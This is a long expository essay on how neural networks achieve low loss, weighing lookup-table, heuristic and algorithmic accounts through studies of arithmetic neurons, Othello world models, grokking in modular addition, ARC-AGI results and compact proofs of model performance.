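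Networks' predictions also match short-sequence statistics less closely as training continues and size increases. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions first track single-word frequencies, then pairs, then longer sequences, and that larger networks move further from the short ones. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) reports a correlation with five-word statistics of 0.57 for a network with 70 million weights and 0.44 for one with 2.8 billion. The statistics came from Wikipedia rather than the networks' own training data, so the trend is more informative than the exact values. However, Liu and colleagues found that text generated by larger models agrees slightly more with their exact lookup, which has no length limit. Larger networks may be partly replacing short sequences with longer memorised ones.

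Networks are also not especially good at learning arbitrary tables. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) trained transformers on artificial languages in which a table of arbitrary probabilities determines the next symbol. Estimating those probabilities by simple counting worked better. Transformers do far better than counting on real text, so their advantage there presumably comes from structure that an arbitrary table lacks.

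### Too many dimensions to fill

The Cover and Hart bound assumes unlimited data, and in practice the nearest stored example may be far away. Suppose each input consists of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and we want stored examples at a spacing of 0.1 in every direction. That takes about 10 examples for one number, 100 for two and

10^*d* for *d* numbers.

Ten numbers already require 10 billion examples. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the training set has 50,000 images.

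*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues against the idea that networks interpolate. The paper counts a prediction as interpolation only if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training data, which in two dimensions is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. For points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions, where *d* is large, a 1988 theorem implies that it takes around 2^(*d*/2)/*d* points before new ones usually fall inside the hull. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions and 6 × 10²⁷ for 200. *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024) derives similar exponential requirements for other distributions.

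Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary combinations of pixels, most of which look like static. But Balestriero and colleagues argue that new photographs can still fall outside the hull of the training data if this low-dimensional set curves through many dimensions. For example, if the only two training points lie on an arc, the points between them on the arc are not on the straight line that joins them, so they lie outside the hull.

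They also tested representations from an ImageNet-trained network that encodes each image as 512 numbers. When they used only 10 of those numbers, at least 90% of test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 30 numbers, the share was 14% for handwritten digits, 1% for ImageNet and 0% for CIFAR10. Since such networks classify images well, the researchers conclude that good performance doesn't depend on interpolation in this sense.

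Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepts the geometric result but objects to the choice of space. In the arc example, each point can be described by a single number, its position along the arc, and the new points lie between the old ones on that scale. He looked for similar hidden coordinates in an image classifier by training a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the classifier's last hidden layer into a few numbers and then reconstruct them. Four or eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy, and in that smaller space most test images lay inside the hull of the training images.

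Balestriero and colleagues had already warned against judging interpolation from compressed data. They took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and applied eight standard methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. In the resulting pictures, many corners wrongly appeared inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot checked that the classifier still worked from his compressed numbers, so they probably preserve what it uses. But he tested only small networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR10, and a language model's representations may not compress as well.

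His more useful finding is that the hull hardly matters. In a space of 16 numbers, where about half the test images lay outside the hull, distance to the nearest training example predicted errors better than whether an image was inside the hull. Images outside the hull but close to a training example were usually classified correctly, while those inside but far from any example were more likely to be misclassified. We would expect this from a system that answers by similarity to stored examples. Copying a neighbour's label works just as well outside the hull, so Balestriero and colleagues' argument does not rule out such a system.

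Their argument does rule out interpolation between raw images, which leaves the learned representation to explain most of the performance on new inputs. Two photographs of herons may differ in nearly every pixel. If a network gives them nearby representations and places a photograph of a crane further from both, it has done most of the classification before interpolation begins, and interpolation explains only the last and easiest step.

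### Storing programs instead of answers

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, has a version of the account that can explain performance on new inputs. As Bonnasse-Gahot describes it, Chollet's 2021 textbook held that networks generalise locally, doing well close to their training data and badly further away. By October 2024 he was describing the stored items as programs, each of which maps a whole set of situations to suitable responses. In a talk with Mike Knoop, his partner in running a prize for the benchmark, he called a language model a "database of skill programs". Knoop and Chollet (2024) published the notes from the talk as *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*.

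In Chollet's view, a model with unlimited memory would be a lookup table. A real model has limited capacity, so it must build new programs from pieces of old ones, and this reuse lets it generalise a little. A prompt works like a database query that retrieves one or more programs and applies them to the input. Chollet placed language models somewhere between organised knowledge and general models such as an algorithm for addition.

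Chollet also made a falsifiable prediction, which most versions of the account do not. He argued that performance depends purely on how familiar a task is, and that a model without a suitable program will fail even if the task is simple. His example was the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. According to Chollet, language models could decode it for shifts that commonly appear online but failed on unusual ones. A program for shifting letters by any amount would have handled both.

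ARC-AGI tests this prediction directly. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic notions such as counting and simple geometry, and the organisers keep the evaluation puzzles private. In October 2024, the best language models scored 21% on the public leaderboard.

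One of those models, OpenAI's o1, was already hard for the theory to explain. It writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and can backtrack and try other steps. In the same talk, Knoop called it the biggest genuine improvement in generalisation in a commercial model since 2019. He described the change as a move from memorising answers to memorising reasoning, which differs considerably from the idea of a lookup table.

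### What the newer scores rule out

Language models can solve such puzzles, contrary to the prediction that they would fail. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a verified score of 97.5% for the Anthropic model of that name on the original benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3, a later version, models must discover for themselves how interactive environments work. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model under the foundation's standard conditions.

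If the private tasks stayed private, the training data didn't contain their answers, so scores like these can't be explained by retrieval of stored answers and are inconsistent with the claim that models fail at any simple task they weren't trained on. The puzzles differ from one another by design, so the scores are evidence about performance under a changed input distribution as well as test loss.

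They provide less evidence about recombination of stored methods. Knoop and Chollet report that in 2020, before anyone used language models on the benchmark, a combination of programs that blindly searched sequences of hand-written operations could solve nearly half the puzzles. A puzzle can therefore be new even if every operation in its solution is familiar. Developers can also train models on large numbers of similar puzzles, which brings the private ones closer to the training data without revealing any of them.

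Reasoning in steps makes recombination even more powerful. A model may write steps that each closely resemble steps in its training data but together reach a conclusion found in no training example. Chollet compares stored skill to a road network and intelligence to a company that builds roads. But a model can solve many new problems by combining skills it has already stored, and a benchmark score records only whether its answers are correct, not how it reached them.

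It also doesn't show how much the network contributed. On the day of the 62.7% result, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same benchmark with different surrounding software, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. The network's weights alone would not explain that difference.

Open mathematical problems allow a cleaner test of retrieval because they have no known answer that a network could have stored. A correct proof from a network would rule out retrieval but not recombination, since mathematicians often prove new theorems by applying known techniques in a new order.

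The recombination account risks fitting every possible result, because even column addition recombines stored digit sums. To rule anything out, the account has to limit how many methods the network stores and specify how the network selects and combines them. Settling either point requires looking inside the network.

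## Do trained networks contain heuristics or algorithms?

Arithmetic is a convenient place to start because we know the right answer to every question, and a network could find it with a familiar algorithm, with one that nobody has thought of, or from memory. Nikankin and colleagues examined how four language models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B) do arithmetic without extra training in it. A typical question was "226 − 68 =". The numbers went up to 300, and every answer was a single token, so a model had to produce the whole answer at once instead of digit by digit.

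### Which neurons do the arithmetic

To find the components that matter, the researchers ran a model on 21 + 17 and recorded every component's output. They then ran it on 226 − 68, but replaced one component's output with the recorded one. If this made 158 less likely or 38 more likely, that component had helped to produce the answer.

These models are transformers, which consist mainly of attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs, which are blocks of neurons that process the information at each position separately. In Llama3-8B, three attention heads mattered for all four operations. They copied the first number, the operator and the second number to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network computed the answer. To check this, the researchers kept only the components that mattered and fixed the rest at their average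 output. The components they kept accounted for 96% to 98% of the model's performance on addition, subtraction and division, and 90% on multiplication.

Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%), or 3,200 over 16 layers, were enough for any one operation. Plots of how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers showed simple patterns. Some neurons respond when an input or the result lies in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, such as 2 after division by 5, or to a pattern of digits. A few respond when the two inputs are equal. An automatic test compared the questions that activated a neuron most with the questions a simple rule would cover, and counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match. It matched 91% of the neurons to at least one rule.

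The 3,200 neurons could hold a lookup table. There are about 90,000 ordered pairs of numbers up to 300, and storing a ten-bit answer for each takes 0.9 million bits. The neurons have roughly 39 million weights between them, which can store 140 million bits at 3.6 bits per weight. Since a table would fit, the evidence against one is that the neurons respond to broad patterns.

The sum 42 + 212 = 254 fits two of the addition neurons that the researchers list. One of them, in the last layer, responds to results in and around the 250s, and the ten numbers it promotes most are exactly 250 to 259. The other sits in an earlier layer and responds to inputs that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as 42 and 212 both do. Neurons of this kind often pass on information for later layers to use instead of promoting the answer themselves. Two remainders of 2 add up to 4, so a later neuron could promote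 numbers that end in 4 or 9. Suppose another rule promotes even numbers, because both inputs are even. If each rule is worth one point, the scores are:

| Possible answer | In the 250s | Ends in 4 or 9 | Even | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 254 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 259 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 252 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 264 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 257 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a real network, many more neurons take part, and they contribute different amounts. But the example shows how a network can get a sum wrong even when it has all the rules it needs. If the rule for even numbers doesn't respond to the pair being added, 254 and 259 tie.

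Next, the researchers silenced all the neurons of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on the questions the heuristic covered fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on other questions. Most answers stayed correct because several other heuristics also favoured them. The researchers then identified which heuristics applied to individual questions and silenced the neurons that best fitted those heuristics. Accuracy fell much further than when they silenced the same number of neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 neurons per layer in this way left almost no correct answers.

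This is good evidence that the rules are more than labels, since the researchers could tell from the rules alone which neurons a question depended on. They suspect that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture. They acknowledge that they defined the types of rule by eye, which favours patterns that people find natural. A model that reads numbers one digit at a time might use a different method.

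### Board positions inside an Othello network

An arithmetic question combines only two numbers, but the right answer in the board game Othello can depend on dozens of earlier moves. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of past moves doesn't directly show which player holds each square.

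*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only lists of moves, such as C5 or F4, without the board or the rules, and had to predict a legal next move. In new games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether it had memorised sequences, the researchers trained a second copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. On new games, including those that began with C5, its error rate was only 0.02%. Memorised sequences can't explain its accuracy in the C5 games, although the researchers note that it may have seen some of the same positions reached through other moves.

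They then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the state of each square from the network's representations. It was wrong on as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the network was untrained. However, this worked only with a nonlinear probe. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that this was because the network encodes squares as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With those labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate.

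A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so both groups also edited the representations. Nanda and colleagues changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single list of numbers at each layer, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The average number of mistakes per position fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.1 with it. Earlier edits by Li and colleagues worked even for positions that can't arise in legal play. The network must therefore use its encoded board to choose moves. The evidence also extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the layout of the board.

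Researchers who traced individual neurons found that the network works out the board from the moves using many local rules, a result that Nikankin and colleagues compare with their own. The obvious algorithm would update the board after every move, but Nanda and colleagues had already pointed out that a transformer would need about 60 layers to do this, one for each move, and this network has eight.

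One such rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This is wrong if B4 or C4 is actually "mine", and later layers then have to correct it. Other neurons recognise arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Neurons in three of the later layers identify about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which helps because corners are never legal at the start but often are towards the end. The researchers could not rule out that a compact algorithm works alongside these rules, but a bag of heuristics was their best guess.

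Nanda and colleagues also found signs of more than one method in the same network. From about the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves before the layer where the full board becomes readable. Fewer squares are empty by that stage of the game, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so simpler rules may be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board changed its predicted moves even late in the game.

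This network has an accurate model of its small world and, as far as anyone can tell, computes it with heuristics, even though people often treat having a world model as the opposite of relying on heuristics.

### Accurate predictions from a faulty map

Legal moves are weaker evidence of a correct model than they seem. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because a column is rarely full.

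The researchers therefore look at longer continuations. If two positions differ, some sequence of moves must be legal from one and illegal from the other, though it may be long. The first test is whether a model accepts the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same position. The second is whether, when two histories lead to different positions, the model accepts a continuation that is legal from only one of them after that history and rejects it after the other. The random program fails the second test because it accepts every continuation.

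They applied these tests to transformers they had trained on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, which their data represents as 4,580 intersections. The networks chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. Probes could also read the current location from the networks' representations. But the tests revealed many contradictions. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' directions implied, it contained streets with impossible orientations and streets that passed over others. The networks' routes also failed when the researchers forced detours on them, whereas a program with the right map would plan again from wherever the detour left it.

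The Othello network that Li and colleagues trained on random games passed the new tests, but the one they trained on championship games failed. Random play reaches strange positions that good players avoid, which may force a network to learn rules that hold more widely. But there were also far fewer championship games, about 140,000, so the difference in results could be due to the number of games rather than their variety.

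Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test something else, namely how a network adapts to a new task. For Othello, they assign each board position a label of 0 or 1 at random, train the network briefly on a few labelled examples and see how it labels other games. They repeat this with many random assignments and measure two things:

respecting positions = P(same label | same position),

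distinguishing positions = P(different labels | different positions).

Both tests are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. The Othello networks tended to give the same label to different positions that had the same legal next moves. That grouping is good enough for the task they had trained on, but it loses much of the information about the board.

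Their main example comes from physics. They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer to predict the planets' positions, which it did accurately even for new solar systems. They then trained it on a small amount of data about the gravitational force on each planet, but it predicted the forces poorly. When they searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, the result looked nothing like Newton's law of gravitation and differed between sets of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data and says the reason is unclear.

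The missing forces don't by themselves show that the network lacked an algorithm. The simulation left out the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit is essentially an ellipse. Before Newton, Johannes Kepler predicted such orbits accurately using geometry, without a concept of gravitational force. A network that fitted an ellipse to the first few positions and continued it would have a compact method for every solar system in the data, and its training would not have rewarded it for representing forces. The changing formulas are better evidence of heuristics, though they describe the network after the extra training on forces and may not reflect how it predicts orbits.

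### A network that learned trigonometry

The clearest example of an algorithm in a trained network comes from modular addition. *Deep learning as program synthesis* describes a small transformer that learns to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, so the answer is 17. The network trains on about 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs.

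The network first memorises the training pairs. If training continues, accuracy on the held-out pairs eventually jumps from chance to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps, a change called grokking. Memorisation and the later method both fit the training data, and the essay attributes the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

After the jump, the weights carry out a procedure with three steps:

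1. Represent each number *a* as a position on several circles, using cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113, and each circle has its own whole number *k*.
2. Add the two angles with the standard identities, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. Give each possible answer *c* a score equal to the sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over all the circles.

The right answer scores 1 on every circle, because the angle is then a whole number of turns. For 70 + 60, the right answer is 17. The wrong answer 18 scores 0.998 on a circle with *k* = 1, but 0.44 on one with *k* = 20 and −0.86 on one with *k* = 47, for example. Over these three circles, 17 has a total of 3 and 18 a total of 0.58. This larger gap is why the network uses several circles, even though one would be enough without rounding errors or noise.

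The evidence comes from the network's weights. Early in training, the table that turns numbers into representations has little visible structure. Later it contains sines and cosines at a few frequencies, which appear around the time the network starts to get held-out pairs right. Weights further along in the network match the terms of the trigonometric identities, and removing parts of the procedure confirms what they do. The network switches methods gradually. The procedure forms first, and accuracy jumps slightly later, when the memorised answers disappear.

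This network is tiny, its task has a neat mathematical structure, and its algorithm works only for the numbers from 0 to 112. But one can check every input in that range, and so find even rare failures that would barely change the average.

Nikankin and colleagues looked for a similar change in Pythia-6.9B, using snapshots from step 23,000 of its training to step 143,000, and found none. The final heuristics appeared gradually, and at the earlier snapshots they already accounted for an average of 79% of what all the heuristics contributed. Silencing heuristic neurons ruined the model's arithmetic at every snapshot. But the first snapshot is the earliest at which the model was any good at arithmetic, so the study can't show what came before. The modular addition network also changed its method long after it had fitted all its training pairs. Pythia may never have come near that point, since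 even the finished model gets only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right.

### Two general hypotheses

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* takes results like those on arithmetic and Othello as typical of neural networks. On this view, a network handles new inputs by combining heuristics in ways that didn't occur in training. If it searches or plans, it does that with heuristics too. The post proposes explaining what a network did on a single input by listing the heuristics involved, perhaps between 1,000 and a million of them. The list should be faithful to the computation, complete, free of unnecessary heuristics and understandable to people.

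The post warns that the evidence is biased, since researchers can find simple rules more easily than complex structures. A deeper problem is that the definition barely specifies how the rules fit together. Every logic gate in a computer chip is a simple, local function that people can understand, so a chip running a chess program would also count as a bag of heuristics. A complete list of its gates would be accurate, but we would not learn from it that the chip was playing chess, let alone how. A list of a million heuristics could have the same defect even if each entry were clear.

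In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman makes the opposite generalisation from the modular addition network. He suggests that training is in effect a search for short programs that explain the data. He defines a program as a solution made of simple pieces, each of which depends on only a few inputs. A piece that depended on all of them would be a lookup table. His other main example is InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons responds to dog heads and gets its strongest inputs from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The network also uses the same edge detectors for wheels, faces and buildings, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine.

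Furman adds indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues showed that networks can memorise random labels, yet networks generalise when the labels are real. Furman explains this by a preference for short programs, which exist for real labels but not for random ones. He also notes that networks with different designs often learn similar representations, as one would expect if they were finding similar programs.

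Nobody has found a clean program in most networks, but Furman argues that this may be because interpretability tools work at the wrong level. He imagines neuroscientists studying the chip in an old games console by measuring and damaging single transistors. The chip is running a program, but they would see a mess, with one transistor involved in the score, the graphics and the sound. He argues that the networks in which researchers have found clean programs may be those whose design or training happened to make the programs legible.

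This is a reasonable defence, but if clean circuits count in favour of the hypothesis and messy ones don't count against it, then looking inside networks can't refute it. Furman accepts that such findings can only make the hypothesis plausible, so the case for it rests mostly on the indirect evidence. But other accounts fit that evidence too. A network that learned a good measure of similarity would also do well on real labels and badly on random ones, and networks trained on similar data might well learn similar measures.

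Furman also says his hypothesis isn't yet precise. Programs are discrete, and a small change can turn one into another, while a network's weights vary continuously. If a network's weights change gradually from ones that run a program to ones that run the same program with an extra subroutine, there is no obvious point at which the subroutine appears. He doesn't have a full explanation of how training could find short programs, either. General methods for finding them take exponential time at best, whereas training only makes small local improvements.

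### Inputs on which they disagree

The two hypotheses conflict less than their names suggest, because both describe a network's computation as a combination of simple local pieces. Their examples are also nearly the same. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* illustrates a heuristic with a rule that promotes "dog" when it detects a dog's ears and snout.

An algorithm can also look like a bag of heuristics up close. A chip can add two numbers with a few layers of logic gates, many of them working at the same time. Each gate applies a trivial rule to a few signals, and none goes through the digits from right to left carrying ones. Someone who examined the gates individually might report a collection of unrelated rules. The circuit is an algorithm because a short recipe specifies all the gates, for numbers of any length. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and does much of its work in parallel,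 so an algorithm inside one could easily look like a collection of unrelated rules too.

Suppose a network had one neuron for each block of ten possible answers, from 0–9 up to 990–999, and one for each final digit. Together, those 110 neurons could identify every whole number up to 999. If each neuron always responded when it should, the network would add reliably over that range, yet each neuron would look just like those that Nikankin and colleagues found. A neuron that responds to a remainder of 2 after division by 5 also resembles one position on a circle with period 5. The rules in Llama3-8B and the circles that Goodfire found in another model may therefore be partly the same thing described at different levels. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circular features but argue that they are only part of the mechanism.

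The better reason to call Llama3-8B's method a bag of heuristics is that its rules have gaps. Some neurons don't respond to every input their rule covers, and the model answers 97% of additions correctly but only 84% of multiplications. Rules learned one at a time would leave such gaps. Still, the gaps aren't conclusive evidence, because a network could also carry out a proper algorithm inaccurately.

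Settling this requires inputs for which a general procedure and a set of separate rules would give different answers. For example, one could train a language model on text that excludes every sum with an answer in the 250s but keeps those numbers in other contexts. A network that learns a general procedure should still answer 254 for 42 + 212. A network that learns a separate rule for each range would have no examples for learning the 250s rule, and would probably answer with a number from a neighbouring range. Researchers cannot run this test on a finished model whose training data already contains such sums, which is one reason small purpose-built networks are useful.

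Some of the experiments above come close to such a test. On detours where a correct map and a set of learned heuristics lead to different turns, the Manhattan networks behaved as if they relied on heuristics. The Othello network did better. It still predicted the legal moves when researchers edited its encoded board into a position that can't arise in play, so its rules for getting from the board to the moves hold well beyond its training data. But the edits bypassed the rules that compute the board, so they don't test how widely those rules hold. For modular addition, the network's success on held-out pairs is enough to rule out a lookup table of the training pairs.

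### Small networks and large ones

Most of this evidence comes from small networks trained for a single task on one kind of data, such as the modular addition network, the original Othello network and the networks for taxi routes and orbits. The main exception is the arithmetic study, which covers general-purpose models released between 2021 and 2024. The rules described in that study resemble the last-digit features that Lindsey and colleagues found in a later commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

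None of these experiments let a model write out intermediate steps before answering, as reasoning models do, and the answer could be considerably different for models that do. A model that writes out column addition needs to add only two digits and a carry at each step, and a handful of heuristics could do that reliably. The text it has already written records the carry and its place in the sum. Together, the heuristics and the text would carry out an algorithm that works for numbers of almost any length, although someone examining the neurons during any one step would find only heuristics. To test such a model, one would have to follow the whole calculation and check, for example, whether it handles the carry as reliably at the thirtieth digit as at the third.

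## What must a formal explanation of low loss contain?

Suppose someone claims that a language model has low loss because it stores its training data and interpolates. To test the claim, we would have to calculate a loss from it and compare the result with the network's actual loss. This is easy for the adding machine with a literal table of 3,000 sums. The calculation needs seven parts:

1. An exact claim about the loss. The machine's average loss is about 5.3 bits.
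2. An input distribution. All 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 are equally likely.
3. The stored content, here 3,000 pairs with their sums.
4. A rule for reading it. If the machine finds the pair, it gives the stored sum a probability of 1. Otherwise it gives each of the 199 possible sums the same probability.
5. A derivation of the loss. The loss is zero on 30% of the pairs and log₂ 199 ≈ 7.6 bits on the other 70%, and 0.7 × 7.6 ≈ 5.3.
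6. An error bound, which limits how far the calculated loss can be from the real one. Here there is no error apart from rounding, because the description of the machine is exact.
7. A cost, meaning the length of the description and the amount of calculation. Here it is 3,000 rows and a line of arithmetic.

Without a limit on resources, one could supply the other six parts by running the network on every possible input and writing down what it does. The result would be accurate but wouldn't explain anything.

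For a language model, the informal lookup-table account omits most of the items on this list. It doesn't put a number on "low loss", and people often don't specify whether they mean training loss or test loss. It also doesn't identify which passages the weights store or how the network measures similarity, so we can't derive a loss from it. Khandelwal and colleagues specified a store and a rule for reading it, but their store was separate from the network, and they measured the combined system's loss by running it instead of deriving it.

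A bag of heuristics also needs a combination rule, which sets how much each heuristic counts and how the totals become probabilities. In the earlier example of 42 + 212, the right answer, 254, scored three points, three wrong answers scored two each and another scored one. Suppose these are the only candidates. If each point doubles an answer's weight, 254 gets a probability of 8/22 and the loss is about 1.5 bits. If each point multiplies the weight by 100, the probability is 97% and the loss is 0.04 bits. The heuristics and the top answer are the same in both cases. Nikankin and colleagues identified the heuristics in a real model and showed that their effects add up, but they measured the model's accuracy and didn't calculate it from the heuristics.

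### Proofs shorter than checking every input

For a very small network, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, supply all seven parts. Their claims concern accuracy, though they expect that extending the method to loss would take only a little more work. The network is a one-layer transformer that reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The researchers trained 151 copies, which were right on an average of 99.92% of the 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible inputs. For each copy they proved statements of the form

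average accuracy over all inputs ≥ *b*.

The most obvious proof runs the network on every input and counts the correct answers. It treats the network as a lookup table, with 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. At the other extreme, a proof that accuracy is at least 0% takes no computation. A compact proof takes less computation than the first and gives a better bound than the second. To find one, the researchers had to work out how the network picks the largest number.

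The network's single attention head gives each input number a weight and copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. The order of the numbers hardly matters, but the weight grows by a factor of about 3.4 on average each time the number goes up by one. At that rate, three 39s together get slightly less weight than one 40.

Because the head takes a weighted average, the proof can skip most inputs. For example, if the network correctly answers 40 whenever 40 and a final 17 appear with only 5s or only 12s, it must also be right when 5s and 12s are mixed, as in 5, 12, 40, 17. The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers. There are far fewer of these, and the proof can reuse many of the calculations. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

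Still shorter proofs consider the parts of the network separately and assume the worst about each. This can be far too pessimistic. Suppose one part adds 0 to the right answer's score when some number is small and 10 when it is large, while another part does the opposite. Their sum is always 10, but the two separate minimums add up to 0. The researchers reduced such losses by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which in this example gives the correct 10. On the real network, the trick doubled the guarantee at about the same cost:

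| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Treat parts separately, with the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Treat parts separately, without it | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

Shorter proofs tended to need more understanding of the network and to give looser bounds. The bounds also depended on how accurate that understanding was. Several proofs assume that the attention a network gives a number depends only on the number's size, which is nearly but not exactly true. Among proofs of the same length, the bound was usually tighter for networks that fit this assumption more closely.

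The guarantees are still well below the networks' actual accuracy. A guarantee of 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs unaccounted for, while the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong. The researchers also say their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and they could not find a much shorter way to verify that the network copies numbers correctly.

### Testing rival explanations

*Compact Proofs* also offers a way to compare explanations found by other means. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both accuracy and simplicity, since a good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) used it on a kind of network for which two earlier teams had proposed different explanations.

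Each network is given two rearrangements of five objects and has to name the rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that the networks represent a rearrangement by the way it shuffles a small set of points in space. For networks trained on four objects, the points can form the corners of a tetrahedron.

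The proof uses this explanation to construct an idealised version of the trained network. The ideal network treats all pairs symmetrically, so running it once gives the right answer's lead over the other answers' scores on every pair. The proof then bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the right answer leads by 4 in the ideal network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must be right too. The guaranteed accuracy is the share of pairs for which the lead is larger than the greatest possible reduction.

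On 100 trained networks, the check took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but 0% accuracy for about half of them. According to one of the earlier explanations, each neuron responds in the same way to whole families of rearrangements. That explanation described individual neurons correctly, but the proof based on it guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network because the explanation didn't specify enough about how the neurons work together.

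When the researchers examined the networks whose proofs had failed, they found that many didn't fit their explanation. Some, for example, lacked a few of the required combinations of points. The failed proofs revealed a gap in the researchers' understanding that good test accuracy would have hidden.

However, they warn that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, because turning an explanation into a proof involves choices, and one needlessly pessimistic step can ruin the bound. Interventions, such as silencing neurons, can instead support a wrong explanation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the earlier team's interventions on a network that could not work as that team had proposed, and the results still supported the proposed explanation. Much of the evidence for heuristics in language models also comes from interventions.

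### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, doesn't expect such proofs to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that a proof has to allow for every way parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to why it performs well. Suppose a calculation adds 10,000 small errors, each +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are unrelated, the total will typically be about 1 in magnitude. But a proof that can't rule out all the signs agreeing has to allow for a total of 100.

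Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny network. One part of the network passes the last number straight to the output and hardly affects performance. When they simplified that part and bounded the remaining error by a standard method, the accuracy they could guarantee fell to 0.0003%. A better method raised it to 63.3%, but they suspect that in many cases no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer.

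It is often hard to prove that something has no structure. Nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, although almost everyone expects it, because there is no known reason why any digit should be more common. ARC wants to allow this kind of reasoning. A heuristic argument, in its sense, assumes that there is no structure except what someone has pointed out, and then gives a best estimate. (The term has nothing to do with heuristics inside a network.)

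Such an estimate can change when someone points out more structure. For example, if A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time, then each bracket in the statement "(A and B) and (B and C)" is true a quarter of the time. If we treat the brackets as independent, we estimate that the whole statement is true 1/16 of the time. Once we notice that B appears in both, we can correct the estimate to 1/8.

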